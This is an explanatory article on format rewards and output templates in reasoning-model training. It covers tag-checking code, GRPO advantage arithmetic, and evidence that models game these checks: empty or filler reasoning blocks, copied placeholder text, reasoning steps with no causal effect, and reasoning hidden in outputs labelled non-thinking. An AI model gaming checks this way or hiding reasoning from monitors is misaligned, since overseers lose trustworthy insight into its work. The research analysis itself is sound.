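# Format rewards and output templates in reasoning training, and what they preserve

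## Reasoning templates and the difference between form and substance

A format reward is a score that a language model receives during training for the layout of its output, regardless of its content. Developers use format rewards mainly with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The required layout can be as simple as one pair of tags around the reasoning and another around the answer, or it can be a series of sections with names such as plan and check. A short program looks for the tags and adds to the output's score if it finds them. *Ring-Zero* (2026), for example, describes training a trillion-parameter model with a format reward in every stage. A model can keep every tag in place even as its reasoning loses the organisation that the layout suggests, and that loss is much harder to detect than a missing tag.

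### Chains of thought and rewards for answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes each token from the question and all the text so far. Researchers call the intermediate steps it writes before its answer a chain of thought. They first obtained such steps by prompting. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, including a few worked examples or the phrase "Let's think step by step" in the prompt substantially improved performance on complex tasks. The steps can help because a number written early in the chain becomes part of the input for everything after it. But the model doesn't have to use that number, and it may reach its answer from the question alone, which is still part of the input.

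Reinforcement learning shapes a model's chain of thought. The model writes several outputs for a question with a known answer, a checker scores them, and a parameter update makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In mathematics the score is usually an answer reward, which is 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if it does not. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the equivalent for programming, where the checker runs the model's code against tests. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) splits each output into reasoning and a final answer, but its reward formula uses only the final answer, so two outputs with the same answer earn the same reward even if their reasoning differs.

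A reward of 1 means little by itself, since every output may earn it on an easy question. The predominant training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), therefore compares outputs for the same question with one another. DeepSeek sampled 16 per question. Each output's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the group, divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread:

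A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of output i and G is the number of outputs in the group. Rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 become advantages of 1, −1, 1, −1, and if all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Every token in an output gets the same advantage, which, as Mao and colleagues point out, does not mark individual reasoning steps as correct or incorrect.

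Developers can add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting model. DeepSeek gave this penalty a small weight, 0.001, and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 training steps, so the penalty limited drift from a recent version rather than from the original.

It was clear before the current generation of reasoning models that an answer reward can credit bad reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared feedback on each step of a mathematical solution with feedback on its outcome, and the step-by-step feedback gave significantly better results at every amount of training data. One problem with checking only final answers was that some solutions with incorrect reasoning reached the correct answer and passed.

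### Why developers prescribe a breakdown

A developer who asks a model for a plan, then the work, then a check usually wants people to be able to inspect each part. If the answer is wrong, a reader can look in the plan for a mistaken approach and in the work for an arithmetic slip. Inspection also matters for safety, because people and automated monitors read chains of thought for signs of harmful behaviour. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) explains that a monitor can do this only if it can extract meaning from the text. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all report evidence on how legible their models' reasoning is, though they define legibility differently. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two scores, one for whether an unaided person can follow the reasoning and one for whether the text contains the steps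 the model needed to reach its output. Both require a person or another model to read the text. Reasoning that goes down a wrong path can still score well for legibility.

A prescribed breakdown may also improve the answer, if later parts can rely on earlier ones. In *Knowing What to Solve Before How*, Wang and Zhang (2026) train models to write a "preplan" that identifies the type of problem and its pitfalls, then a plan, then the solution. One of their examples is to count the whole-number solutions to 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. A model that went straight to a plan chose the discriminant method and counted 84. With a preplan that identified the form of the equation, the model factored it, found that each factor yields a family of solutions, and got the correct answer, 117.

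Some systems build this reliance into their code. The model in *InftyThink+* (2026) reasons in rounds, and a program splits each output into fields, including a summary, from which it builds the prompt for the next round. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), from the research organisation Ought, explains why such an arrangement can give a stronger guarantee than an ordinary chain of thought. If a second call to the model receives the reasoning from a first call and nothing else that would let it solve the task directly, that reasoning must have contributed to the answer. Nobody can verify this from the text of a single chain of thought. A template inside a single output has the same weakness, because the model can still see the question when it writes the work section and can ignore the plan it wrote before.

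DeepSeek deliberately restricted its requirements to the layout so that it could observe how the model's reasoning would develop without guidance on content. It gave interpretability and later analysis as its reasons for the tags, which mark where the reasoning begins and ends. A template with a plan and a check is meant to shape how the reasoning proceeds, which is harder to enforce.

### Templates, sections and the two rewards

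A template is a required layout for a model's output. The simplest common template has a reasoning block, which is the text between an opening and a closing reasoning tag, followed by an answer block. A named section is a part of the template with a stated purpose, such as plan, observation, prediction or summary. A step marker, such as "Step 1:" or a numbered line, shows where a reasoning step starts but not what the step is for.

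A format reward depends only on an output's layout, and developers usually compute it by pattern matching. In *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025), for instance, the template consists of an analysis, a process and an answer, and an output receives 1 if it follows the layout strictly and 0 otherwise. The format reward in *Omni-Perception Policy Optimization for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (2026) "only checks structural compliance" and is used to discourage outputs that omit the reasoning or the prediction. Developers normally combine the format reward with an answer reward; DeepSeek added the two with equal weight.

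A small word problem shows the limits of this combination. A teacher buys 5 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 3 pencils to each of 17 pupils. How many pencils are left? The template requires a plan, the work, a check and an answer, each inside its own pair of tags. Here are two possible outputs, with the tags written as row labels.

| Section | Output A | Output B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan | Find how many pencils there are in all, find how many the pupils receive, and subtract. | I will plan carefully and then solve the problem. |
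| Work | 5 × 12 = 60. 17 × 3 = 51. 60 − 51 = 9. | 5 × 12 = 60. 17 × 3 = 51. 60 − 51 = 9. |
| Check | 51 pencils given out and 9 left over make 60, and 60 pencils fill 5 boxes of 12. | I have checked this and the result is correct. |
| Answer | 9 | 9 |

Both outputs pass a tag check because they contain all four sections in the right order, and both give the correct answer, so their total rewards are equal. If they belong to the same group, their advantages are equal too. An update based on these two rewards does not favour the real plan over the filler. Training can favour real plans only indirectly, if outputs with real plans and real checks are correct more often.

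### Three things a template might preserve

A template may preserve only its markers, so that the plan, work, check and answer tags all appear in order. It might also preserve the job of each section, so that the plan sets out an approach to this particular problem and the check tests the result. It might even preserve the dependence of the answer on the earlier text, so that an error in the work carries through to the answer and a check that catches the error changes the answer. Format compliance, the share of outputs that pass the format check, measures only the presence of markers. Reasoning has substantive structure when each part does its stated job and later parts use earlier ones.

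A program can find markers, and a reader or a judging model can tell a plan from a promise to plan. But even in output A, no one can tell from the text alone whether the answer depends on the work. Testing this requires altering the work. For example, an experimenter can change the 51 in the work section to 41, correct the subtraction to match, and let the model continue to its answer. If the model answers 19, it has used the work. If it still answers 9, it has either noticed the error or obtained the answer from somewhere else.

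A model can keep using reasoning tags after it has stopped writing any reasoning between them. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models on puzzles with a prompt that showed the layout by putting the words "reasoning process here" between the reasoning tags. By the end of training on futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, one model, Llama 3.2-3B, wrote exactly those words as its reasoning, which would still pass a check for the tags alone.

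A section can also do its job without affecting the answer. Yu and colleagues describe a detailed chain that a third party can easily verify but that has no causal link to the answer. They also describe the reverse, an answer that depends heavily on steps too vague for anyone to verify. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested self-verification steps by altering numbers in the reasoning before them and then asking for the answer. In one example, the verification step was correct, but the model still gave the wrong answer that followed from the altered numbers. They score every step by how much altering it shifts the model's confidence in its original answer, both with the preceding steps intact and with those steps altered too. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, more than 30% of the steps from Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, had almost no effect.

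*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined 1,704 reasoning steps, from 314 cases, that its method had flagged as confabulated. The model's committed answer did not change during any of these steps, and about 90% of them changed that answer's probability by less than 0.001. A sound check would also leave a correct answer unchanged, so stability in any one case proves little. The lack of a single revision across all 314 cases is harder to reconcile with real checking.

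Wang and Zhang give each of the three properties its own term in the reward. One term checks that each tag appears once and in order, another penalises a preplan that starts calculating, and a third comes from a judging model that rates whether the plan follows the preplan. They worried that a model trained with an ordinary answer reward would learn the "mere form" of understanding a problem, writing a respectable analysis and then not using it.

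They also replaced the preplans of their trained models and measured accuracy on 500 MATH problems, taking a majority vote over 16 outputs. With a preplan from a different problem, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 46.8%, so the preplan's content clearly affected the answer. With a generic preplan that had no content, its accuracy fell only to 94.2%, and the drop across the four models ranged from 2.2 to 6.4 percentage points. These drops were probably small largely because the models could still write a full plan and solution after the filler. A template with a plan section and a work section also lets a model do its reasoning in the work section after an empty plan. If a real plan raises accuracy by only a few points over an empty one, the answer reward gives the model only a weak incentive to keep writing real plans.

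### The question in testable form

To test whether a format reward slows the loss of substantive structure in a model also trained with an answer reward, researchers could compare two training runs with the same starting model, questions, prompt and answer reward, adding the format reward to only one. The starting model would need to write outputs like A already, since a model that begins with filler has no substantive structure to lose. At intervals, the researchers would judge the content of the plans and checks, and alter them to see whether the answer changes. If outputs like B replace outputs like A equally fast in both runs, the format reward has preserved only the layout.

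Format rewards could plausibly help or hurt reasoning. *Think Twice* (2025), which trains a model to reason before it judges other models' responses, reports that without format checks the model skipped the reasoning and wrote only its final verdict. A format reward can evidently keep the reasoning section from disappearing. *InftyThink+* omits the format reward because a malformed output breaks the next round and so already forfeits the answer reward, and because an extra reward for layout might steer training towards "superficial template matching" at the expense of better reasoning. The paper does not measure this predicted effect.

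Any such comparison also needs a measure of structure that doesn't depend on tags. The model trained without a format reward may drop the plan tag but keep planning in ordinary prose, and a program that looks for plans only between tags would count this as a loss of planning.

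## How format checks are written, and outputs that pass them without reasoning

Most format checks are a few lines of code that use a regular expression, a compact notation for patterns in text. A typical expression for a reasoning template matches an opening reasoning tag, any characters, then a closing tag. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a ready-made check of this kind in TRL, a library for training language models with reinforcement learning. The function returns 1.0 if the tags enclose the reasoning and 0.0 otherwise.

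Because "any characters" includes none, an output with nothing between its tags passes. Hugging Face's tests for the function list such an output as a valid example, so the library's developers evidently knew that empty blocks would pass. Another valid example has an unrelated tag inside the reasoning, so a developer could add tags for planning and checking within the block and outputs would still pass. TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, includes a slightly stricter reward for a number puzzle. It gives a point for reasoning only if the reasoning text is not empty, but a single word is enough.

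### From matching tags to counting them

DeepSeek used a tag check of this kind, weighted equally with the answer reward, to train R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company avoided neural reward models, networks that learn to score outputs, because a model in large-scale training tends to exploit their mistakes and retraining them takes a lot of compute. A fixed rule avoids both problems, but this one checks only the tags.

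R1-Zero's reasoning sometimes mixed English and Chinese, which made it hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward equal to the fraction of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. If the target is English and 180 of 200 words are English, the reward is 0.9. This reward depends on the text inside the block, but only on which language its words are in, so outputs A and B from the pencil problem would get nearly the same score. The reward slightly lowered performance in DeepSeek's comparison, but the company kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read.

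A pass-or-fail check scores an output that lacks one tag the same as an output that lacks all of them. Open-R1, Hugging Face's open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1, also has a reward that gives partial credit by counting tags. *SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a version adapted for training on logic puzzles. Each of the four tags adds 0.25 if it appears exactly once. The order of the tags doesn't matter, so an output with its answer block before its reasoning block would still score 1.

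The SATQuest code adds a second format score, which depends on the order of the blocks. It searches for a reasoning block followed by an answer block and divides the length of the matched text by the length of the whole output. An output of 1,000 characters with 200 outside the template scores 0.8. The pattern allows at most one whitespace character between the two blocks, so a blank line between them reduces the score to zero. An empty reasoning block is not penalized. Zhao and colleagues gave each of the two format scores a weight of 0.05, compared with 1.0 for a correct answer.

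Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, use a finer scale. They train a model to watch a film clip and speak as one of the characters, with a template of three blocks for perception, reasoning and the spoken line. Each of the six tags adds 0.5 if it appears exactly once and subtracts 0.5 otherwise. The correct order adds 1. Beginning with the opening perception tag adds 0.5 and failing to do so subtracts 1, and the same amounts apply to ending with the closing answer tag. Scores therefore run from −5 to 5. An output missing only the closing perception tag gets 2 for its tags, 0 for order and 1 for its start and end, a total of 3.

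Such a scale separates a nearly correct layout from a badly wrong one, which Wang and colleagues expected would make training smoother. They first trained the model on about 2,300 worked examples to keep the layout from collapsing during reinforcement learning. The scale checks only the tags, so three empty blocks in the right order would also score 5, although the other rewards in this system fall to zero if a block they need is empty.

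### Weighing the layout against the answer

Developers also have to decide how much a correct layout should count. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which every character either always tells the truth or always lies and the solver has to work out which is which. A valid layout scores 1 and an invalid one −1. The program compares the answer with the solution only if the layout is valid, giving 2 for a full match, −1.5 for a mismatch and −2 if it cannot find an answer.

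In a valid layout, a correct answer thus earns 3 and a wrong answer −0.5. A correct answer in a broken layout earns at most −1, less than a wrong answer in a valid one. That ordering is defensible if the program needs the tags to find the answer, but it gives the tags more weight than their content would justify.

Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, tried to guarantee the opposite. They started from base models, which had no prior training on the template and had to learn the layout and the reasoning together. A correct answer earns 1.0, and the format score is the sum of whichever of these items apply:

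| Feature of the output | Score |
| --- | --- |
| A closing reasoning tag | +0.375 |
| Some text after the reasoning block | +0.375 |
| Invented user turns | −0.75 |
| An empty reasoning block | −0.6 |
| Heavy repetition of lines | −0.5 |
| Missing or unclosed tags | −0.3 |

The two bonuses add up to 0.75, and Kazakov and Javat kept this total below 1.0 so that training would favour correctness over "mere template compliance". This stops the bonuses alone from exceeding the reward for a correct answer, but the penalties can still put a correct answer below a wrong one. Their answer checker strips out the tags and takes the last boxed expression, so it can find a correct answer even if the model never closed its reasoning block. By the weights above, that output gets 1.0 for the answer, no bonuses and a penalty of 0.3, for a total of 0.7, while a wrong answer in a perfect layout gets 0.75.

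The penalty for an empty block is unusual among these designs because it targets missing reasoning directly, but it is slightly too small to cancel the bonuses. An empty block followed by an answer gets a format score of 0.75 − 0.6 = 0.15. If the answer is correct, the total is 1.15, compared with 0.75 for a full page of reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. The model can also avoid the penalty by writing one word between the tags.

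### Counting blocks and step markers

Some checks count parts of the reasoning. In *Think in Blocks*, Zhu, Chen and Mao (2025) train a model to declare how many blocks of reasoning it will write and then to write that many, with a marker between consecutive blocks. Easy questions should get few blocks or none, and hard ones more. The reward subtracts a penalty for any mismatch:

penalty = h(p) × 0.1 × |declared blocks − written blocks|

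Here p is the model's recent accuracy, and h(p) rises linearly from 0 at 75% accuracy to 1 at 90%. At 84% accuracy, h(p) is 0.6, so a model that declares four blocks and writes three loses 0.06. At 75% or below, it loses nothing for the mismatch, so training can focus on correct answers first. Mismatches still persisted, and Zhu and colleagues list them as a limitation.

A perfect match would show only that the model had placed the right number of markers. The blocks also had a somewhat arbitrary meaning in the training examples. Zhu and colleagues had a language model insert markers into finished solutions without changing a word. They told it to put breaks at major steps, such as the move from calculation to verification, but also required the number of breaks to be between half and twice the problem's difficulty rating. A problem rated 8 needed at least four breaks even if its solution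 had two natural parts, so a block count learned from such data partly reflects the difficulty label.

Zhu and colleagues also controlled the number of blocks after training. When they forced the model to write more than six blocks, its correct solutions grew 31.5% longer on average and its accuracy fell from 85.3% to 80.2%. The loss came mostly from easy problems, but accuracy on the hardest ones rose slightly, from 74.9% to 77.0%. In some failures, the model found the correct answer early, then reasoned its way to a wrong one because it had to continue.

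Open-R1 includes a reward for step markers, which it applies to the whole output. The code counts each "Step" with a number and a colon, numbered-list markers such as "1.", lines that begin with a hyphen or an asterisk, and the words "First,", "Second,", "Next," and "Finally,". It then divides by three and caps the result at 1:

reward = min(1, number of markers / 3)

The documentation of *maxent_grpo.rewards*, a separate collection of reward functions, describes a function of the same name as a reward for "explicit step-by-step structure in natural language". A count of markers is a weak proxy for such structure. In the pencil problem, suppose that a pair of reasoning tags encloses the plan, the work and the check, and that the answer has its own tags. Output C matches output B except that its plan reads "First, I will plan carefully. Next, I will solve the problem. Finally, I will check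 it." Output D has an empty reasoning block and the correct answer, 9.

| Reward | A: real plan and check | B: filler | C: filler with markers | D: empty block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tag check and answer, 1 point each | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Zhao and colleagues (SATQuest), answer plus both format scores | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Xie and colleagues, if only the tags count towards format | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
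| Kazakov and Javat | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.15 |
| Open-R1's step markers alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

None of the rewards scores A higher than B. Kazakov and Javat's penalty distinguishes the empty block from the other outputs, and the step-marker reward scores C, which is filler, higher than the only output with a real plan and check.

Models can also learn to pad their reasoning if each step earns a reward. The clearest evidence involves a different kind of reward, from learned scorers that rate each reasoning step. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), Gao, Xu and colleagues trained models with such scorers and found that a model could obtain high rewards by repeating correct but unnecessary steps. To prevent this, they capped the total reward for a chain of reasoning. Open-R1's cap similarly gives no extra reward for a fourth marker, but a model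 can still add three markers to reasoning that has no steps.

Words associated with careful reasoning are also an unreliable sign of it. Xie and colleagues compared the answer rewards of outputs with and without certain words. Outputs containing "verify" or "re-evaluate" scored significantly higher than those without, but outputs containing "recheck" or the unhyphenated "reevaluate" scored lower. The unhyphenated spelling hardly ever appeared, so that result may be noise. Even the solid correlations give developers little reason to reward a word, because a model can learn to write "verify" without verifying anything.

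In *Logic-RL*, Xie and colleagues made a similar comparison for language mixing. They found that outputs containing certain foreign words generally scored lower, and concluded that mixing harms reasoning. DeepSeek, however, found that rewarding the use of one language slightly reduced performance. This is better evidence about cause, because DeepSeek changed the reward and measured the effect. The model in *Logic-RL* may have switched languages more often on puzzles it was going to get wrong anyway.

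### What Xie and colleagues caught, and what their code tests

*Logic-RL* is useful here mainly because it lists the ways the model got around early versions of the reward. The table compares each one with the simplest fix, which is to require every tag exactly once and in the right order.

| Evasion | Would counting and ordering the tags catch it? |
| --- | --- |
| Answering directly, with no reasoning | Only if the tags are missing too |
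| Putting the reasoning inside the answer block | No |
| Guessing repeatedly | No |
| Adding irrelevant nonsense to the answer | No |
| Writing a correct answer in a form the program cannot extract | No, but the answer score would fall |
| Returning to the reasoning after giving an answer | Yes, if the model opens the tags again |
| Repeating the question or writing a phrase such as "thinking process here" | No |

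The last evasion probably came from the prompt, which has the words "reasoning process here" between the reasoning tags. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, Llama 3.2-3B copied the same words from its prompt, so the behaviour is not limited to one model or one set of puzzles.

Xie and colleagues revised their rules repeatedly as they found new evasions, and they describe the result as "nearly unhackable". In the final version, each tag must appear exactly once and in order, the conclusion must be readable and extractable, and the thinking "must include genuine reasoning". They also recommend putting the opening reasoning tag at the end of the prompt, so that the model's output starts inside the reasoning block.

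It is hard to see how a rule could enforce the requirement of genuine reasoning. Xie, Ren and colleagues (2025) released their code under the same title, and its documentation points to a single file for the reward. In public versions of the code, the function that validates the layout accepts or rejects an output by counting the four tags and comparing their positions. It does not examine the text between them. The requirement therefore seems to describe what the researchers wanted rather than a rule the program applied. They did monitor the outputs throughout, and a person who reads outputs and rewrites the rules can catch what the rules miss.

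A pattern could also reject a particular phrase, set a minimum length, or fail any block that repeats the question, but each of these rules excludes only one form of filler. A ban on "thinking process here" would still accept output B's plan, "I will plan carefully and then solve the problem." A rule that required the plan to mention pencils would accept "This problem is about pencils." A rule that required the plan to contain numbers from the question would be worse, because it would accept a bare list of those numbers and reject output A's plan, which describes the right approach without using any numbers.

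A regular expression can only check a plan's text, but whether the plan is any good depends on the problem. "Find the total and subtract" suits the pencil problem but would be useless for a knights-and-knaves puzzle. A program can test some parts of a chain of thought, for instance by reading "17 × 3 = 51" and doing the multiplication. That is a content check, though, and it wouldn't work on a plan written in plain words.

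The model in *Logic-RL* appears to have learned to do more than satisfy the format check. Its average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight characters rose from 19% to 89%, which filler could not plausibly have achieved, and its outputs grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000 during the first thousand training steps. The starting model could probably solve the larger puzzles only rarely without working through them, so the answer reward favoured outputs with real reasoning. On questions that a model can answer straight away, the answer reward does not favour reasoning, and only the tag check still applies.

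### Empty blocks, and reasoning outside them

DeepSeek warns in the model card for DeepSeek-R1 that models in the series sometimes skip their reasoning on certain queries by writing the two tags with only blank lines between them, which can hurt performance. It recommends forcing every output to begin with the opening tag and a line break, which is close to what Xie and colleagues did with their prompt. This ensures that the output starts with a reasoning block, but the model can still close the block after a few words.

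The format reward may not have caused these empty blocks. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the later stages of training also used data from non-reasoning tasks, such as writing, and the model may have learned from this data that some requests can be answered without reasoning. If DeepSeek's check accepted an empty block, as TRL's does, the format reward would not have discouraged empty blocks.

Other developers want the model to leave the block empty when a question is easy, because long reasoning is slow and expensive. Zhu and colleagues add a bonus of 0.1 for an output with no reasoning blocks, which, like their mismatch penalty, shrinks when accuracy is low. A model can earn this kind of reward while still reasoning if it moves the reasoning to a part of the output that the check does not cover.

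*Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in hybrid reasoning models, which decide for each question whether to think at length. During reinforcement learning, such a model may think in an output that the program classifies as non-thinking, and so collect a reward it should not get. One existing remedy is to train the model on suitable examples first, which takes a lot of computation. Another is to set one length limit for all outputs classified as non-thinking, which Gan and colleagues say helps only a little. A limit generous enough for a long proof leaves plenty of room for hidden reasoning on a short sum.

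Gan and colleagues set a separate maximum length for outputs without thinking on each question. They base it on outputs where the model does think, which have a reasoning part followed by a solution part. The length of the solution part indicates how much space a plain written solution needs. On five mathematical benchmarks, the method cut token use by around half compared with the original models, and accuracy improved significantly. On every dataset, less than 10% of the outputs that the program classified as not thinking contained thinking anyway. That is a considerable improvement if the earlier rates were high, but nearly one in ten of these outputs could still be mislabeled.

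The results from *Think in Blocks* suggest that reasoning can be hard to separate from a written solution. When Zhu and colleagues set the maximum number of reasoning blocks to zero, the model's correct outputs still averaged 1,046 tokens, compared with 7,735 for the baseline model, which reasoned freely. A bare answer to a mathematics problem takes a handful of tokens, so most of the 1,046 must have been working or explanation. Accuracy fell to 59.0%, which suggests that this text did not make up for the missing blocks. Some of it may have been a solution written out for the reader, and some may have been the reasoning that led to the answer. The same sentences often serve both purposes, and a limit on length restricts both without distinguishing them.

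## What the training signal can reach inside a template

A format check divides all possible outputs into those that pass and those that fail. Let F be the set of outputs that pass, and let π(y) be the probability that the model writes output y for a given question. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the expected format reward is the probability that an output lies in F:

E[format reward] = Σ π(y), summed over all y in F

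Suppose a model answers the pencil problem with output A (a real plan and check) 50% of the time, output B (filler) 30% of the time, and a malformed output otherwise. Its expected format reward is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. If the model later writes A 5% of the time and B 75%, the expected reward is still 0.8. Moving probability between members of F doesn't change the expected reward, so the format reward provides no incentive to write real content instead of filler and no correction if the model drifts from one to the other. A graded check, such as one that counts tags, has more than two possible scores, but moving probability between outputs with the same score still doesn't change the expected reward.

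*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) makes the same point about any pass-or-fail reward, including an answer reward. The expected reward is "completely flat" over all the ways of spreading probability among passing outputs, so a model that always writes the same correct output scores as well as one that writes thousands of different correct outputs.

Training can still change the relative frequency of outputs that earn the same reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) simulates GRPO with a small table of possible outputs, where each sampled copy of an output raises or lowers that output's score according to its advantage. Suppose a group of eight contains three copies of B and one of A, all correct, and four wrong outputs. Each correct copy has an advantage of 1, so B's score rises three times as much as A's, and B becomes more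 common relative to A. The reverse would happen with three copies of A and one of B, so which output becomes more common depends on chance and on how common each was to begin with.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that, under certain assumptions about the learning rate and output length, GRPO and two related methods are likely to concentrate nearly all the probability for a question on a single strategy. A strategy here is a group of outputs that training tends to reinforce or suppress together. The theorem doesn't show that training favours a strategy with real plans.

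### Eight outputs, early and late

In a hypothetical group of eight outputs, each can earn 1 point for a valid layout and 1 for a correct answer. Early in training, two outputs earn both points, two have a valid layout but a wrong answer, and four earn nothing. Later, all eight have a valid layout and four have a correct answer.

| Stage | Output | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with the answer reward alone |
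| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | Valid layout, right answer (2) | 2 | 1.51 | 1.73 |
| Early | Valid layout, wrong answer (2) | 1 | 0.30 | −0.58 |
| Early | Broken layout, wrong answer (4) | 0 | −0.90 | −0.58 |
| Late | Valid layout, right answer (4) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Late | Valid layout, wrong answer (4) | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Early in training, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.83. The format reward raises the advantage of a well-formatted wrong answer from −0.58 to 0.30, so the update makes every token of that output more likely, including the mistaken arithmetic. Much of the early gain in score can therefore come from layout. In short GRPO runs, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found large gains in strict accuracy and tag use, but only modest gains under a more lenient answer check.

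In the late group, the format reward has no effect. *Evolve on Graph* (2026) includes a short proof of this for any group with equal format scores. If every output has format score f, and output i has answer score a_i, its total reward is

r_i = w_f · f + w_a · a_i

where w_f and w_a are the weights of the two rewards. Subtracting the group's mean removes the first term, and dividing by the standard deviation removes w_a. Doubling the weight of the format reward at this stage would change nothing. The proof also covers a group in which every output fails the check, so a format reward cannot teach a layout that the model never produces.

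The format reward still discourages occasional format errors. If all eight answers are correct but one output has a broken layout, that output's advantage is −2.65 and the others get 0.38. The practitioners' book *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation amplifies differences in groups whose rewards are nearly all the same, and some developers leave the division out. Without it, the broken output would get only −0.875. When Liu, Dong and colleagues removed the division in a tool-calling task in *GDPO* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model was nearly as accurate as under standard GRPO, but none of its outputs had the correct format, compared with 76% under standard GRPO. The correctness reward in this task ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so without the division the format reward may have been too small to matter.

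Now let A and B be two of the four correct outputs in the late group. Both get an advantage of 1. *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rigorous derivation and a lucky guess get the same credit. If all eight outputs are correct, A and B both get an advantage of zero. When Tan and colleagues trained with an answer reward alone, the share of outputs with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that a question contributes almost nothing to the expected update when its rewards barely vary, whether the model has mastered it or always fails.

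Developers can create a contrast in an all-correct group by adding an imaginary output with zero reward. The formula in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) then gives each of eight correct outputs an advantage of 0.33. A and B still get the same advantage, because the extra output provides no information about how the correct ones differ.

### Adding, gating and multiplying

Developers can combine the two rewards in several ways. Let f be 1 if the layout is valid and 0 otherwise, and let a be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The last column applies each rule to the early group above.

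| Rule | Valid layout, right answer | Valid layout, wrong answer | Broken layout, right answer | Broken layout, wrong answer | Early advantage of a well-formatted wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add: f + a | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Count the answer only if the layout is valid: f + f·a | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Count the layout only if the answer is right: a + a·f | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.58 |
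| Multiply: f·a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |

The reward in *Logic-RL* uses the first kind of gate, which checks the format. This keeps outputs that cannot be parsed away from the answer checker, but wrong answers in the correct format still receive the format reward. *What Broke & Why* describes how, when a model cannot produce correct answers, the format reward rises to 1 while accuracy stays at zero. The book recommends rewarding format only when the answer is correct.

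An added format reward is less harmful if the model can already solve some of the problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) describes a number puzzle with 0.1 points for format and up to 0.9 for correctness. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters often learned to collect the format points first, but a 7-billion-parameter model did not. The remedy was to start with larger groups of attempts, so that more groups contained a correct answer for the update to reinforce. If 5% of a model's attempts are correct, a group of four contains at least one correct answer 19% of the time, and a group of sixteen 56% of the time.

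When the format reward is gated on the answer or multiplied by it, the model learns nothing about layout from a group with no correct answers, because all the rewards in the group are equal. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel-R1*, avoided this problem by training in stages. To get a model to explore several lines of reasoning in tagged parallel blocks, they first trained it on examples of the layout. They then trained it on easy mathematics problems with a multiplied reward, which was 1 if the output had both a parallel block and a correct answer, and −1 otherwise. For another version of the model, they sometimes used a reward gated on the answer: 1.2 for a correct answer with a parallel block, 1 for a correct answer without one, and −1 for a wrong answer.

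Lowering the weight of an easy reward is a poor substitute for giving it only when the answer is correct. Liu and colleagues rewarded mathematical solutions for being correct and for staying under 4,000 tokens, and the length limit was much easier to learn. Cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how often outputs exceeded the limit. When they instead gave the length reward only for correct answers, accuracy under GRPO on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, though the share of outputs over the limit rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. Layout is often easy to learn too, so the result probably carries over to format rewards.

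GRPO can also obscure differences between rewards when it adds them before normalising. With two outputs and two pass-or-fail rewards, Liu and colleagues show that total rewards of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as 0 and 2 (−0.71 and 0.71), even though only the output with a total of 2 has met both requirements. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that adding first discards information about trade-offs between rewards. Both papers instead normalise each reward within the group before adding the results, which gives the second pair advantages of −1.41 and 1.41. In the tool-calling task, this raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 76.3% to 80.7% and average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8%.

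Separate normalisation doesn't stop a format reward from reinforcing wrong answers. In the early group of eight, before any further rescaling, each well-formatted wrong answer would get 1 for layout and −0.58 for correctness, a total of 0.42. Separate normalisation doesn't help with filler either. All these methods rely on f and a, which are the same for outputs A and B, so none of them can distinguish the two.

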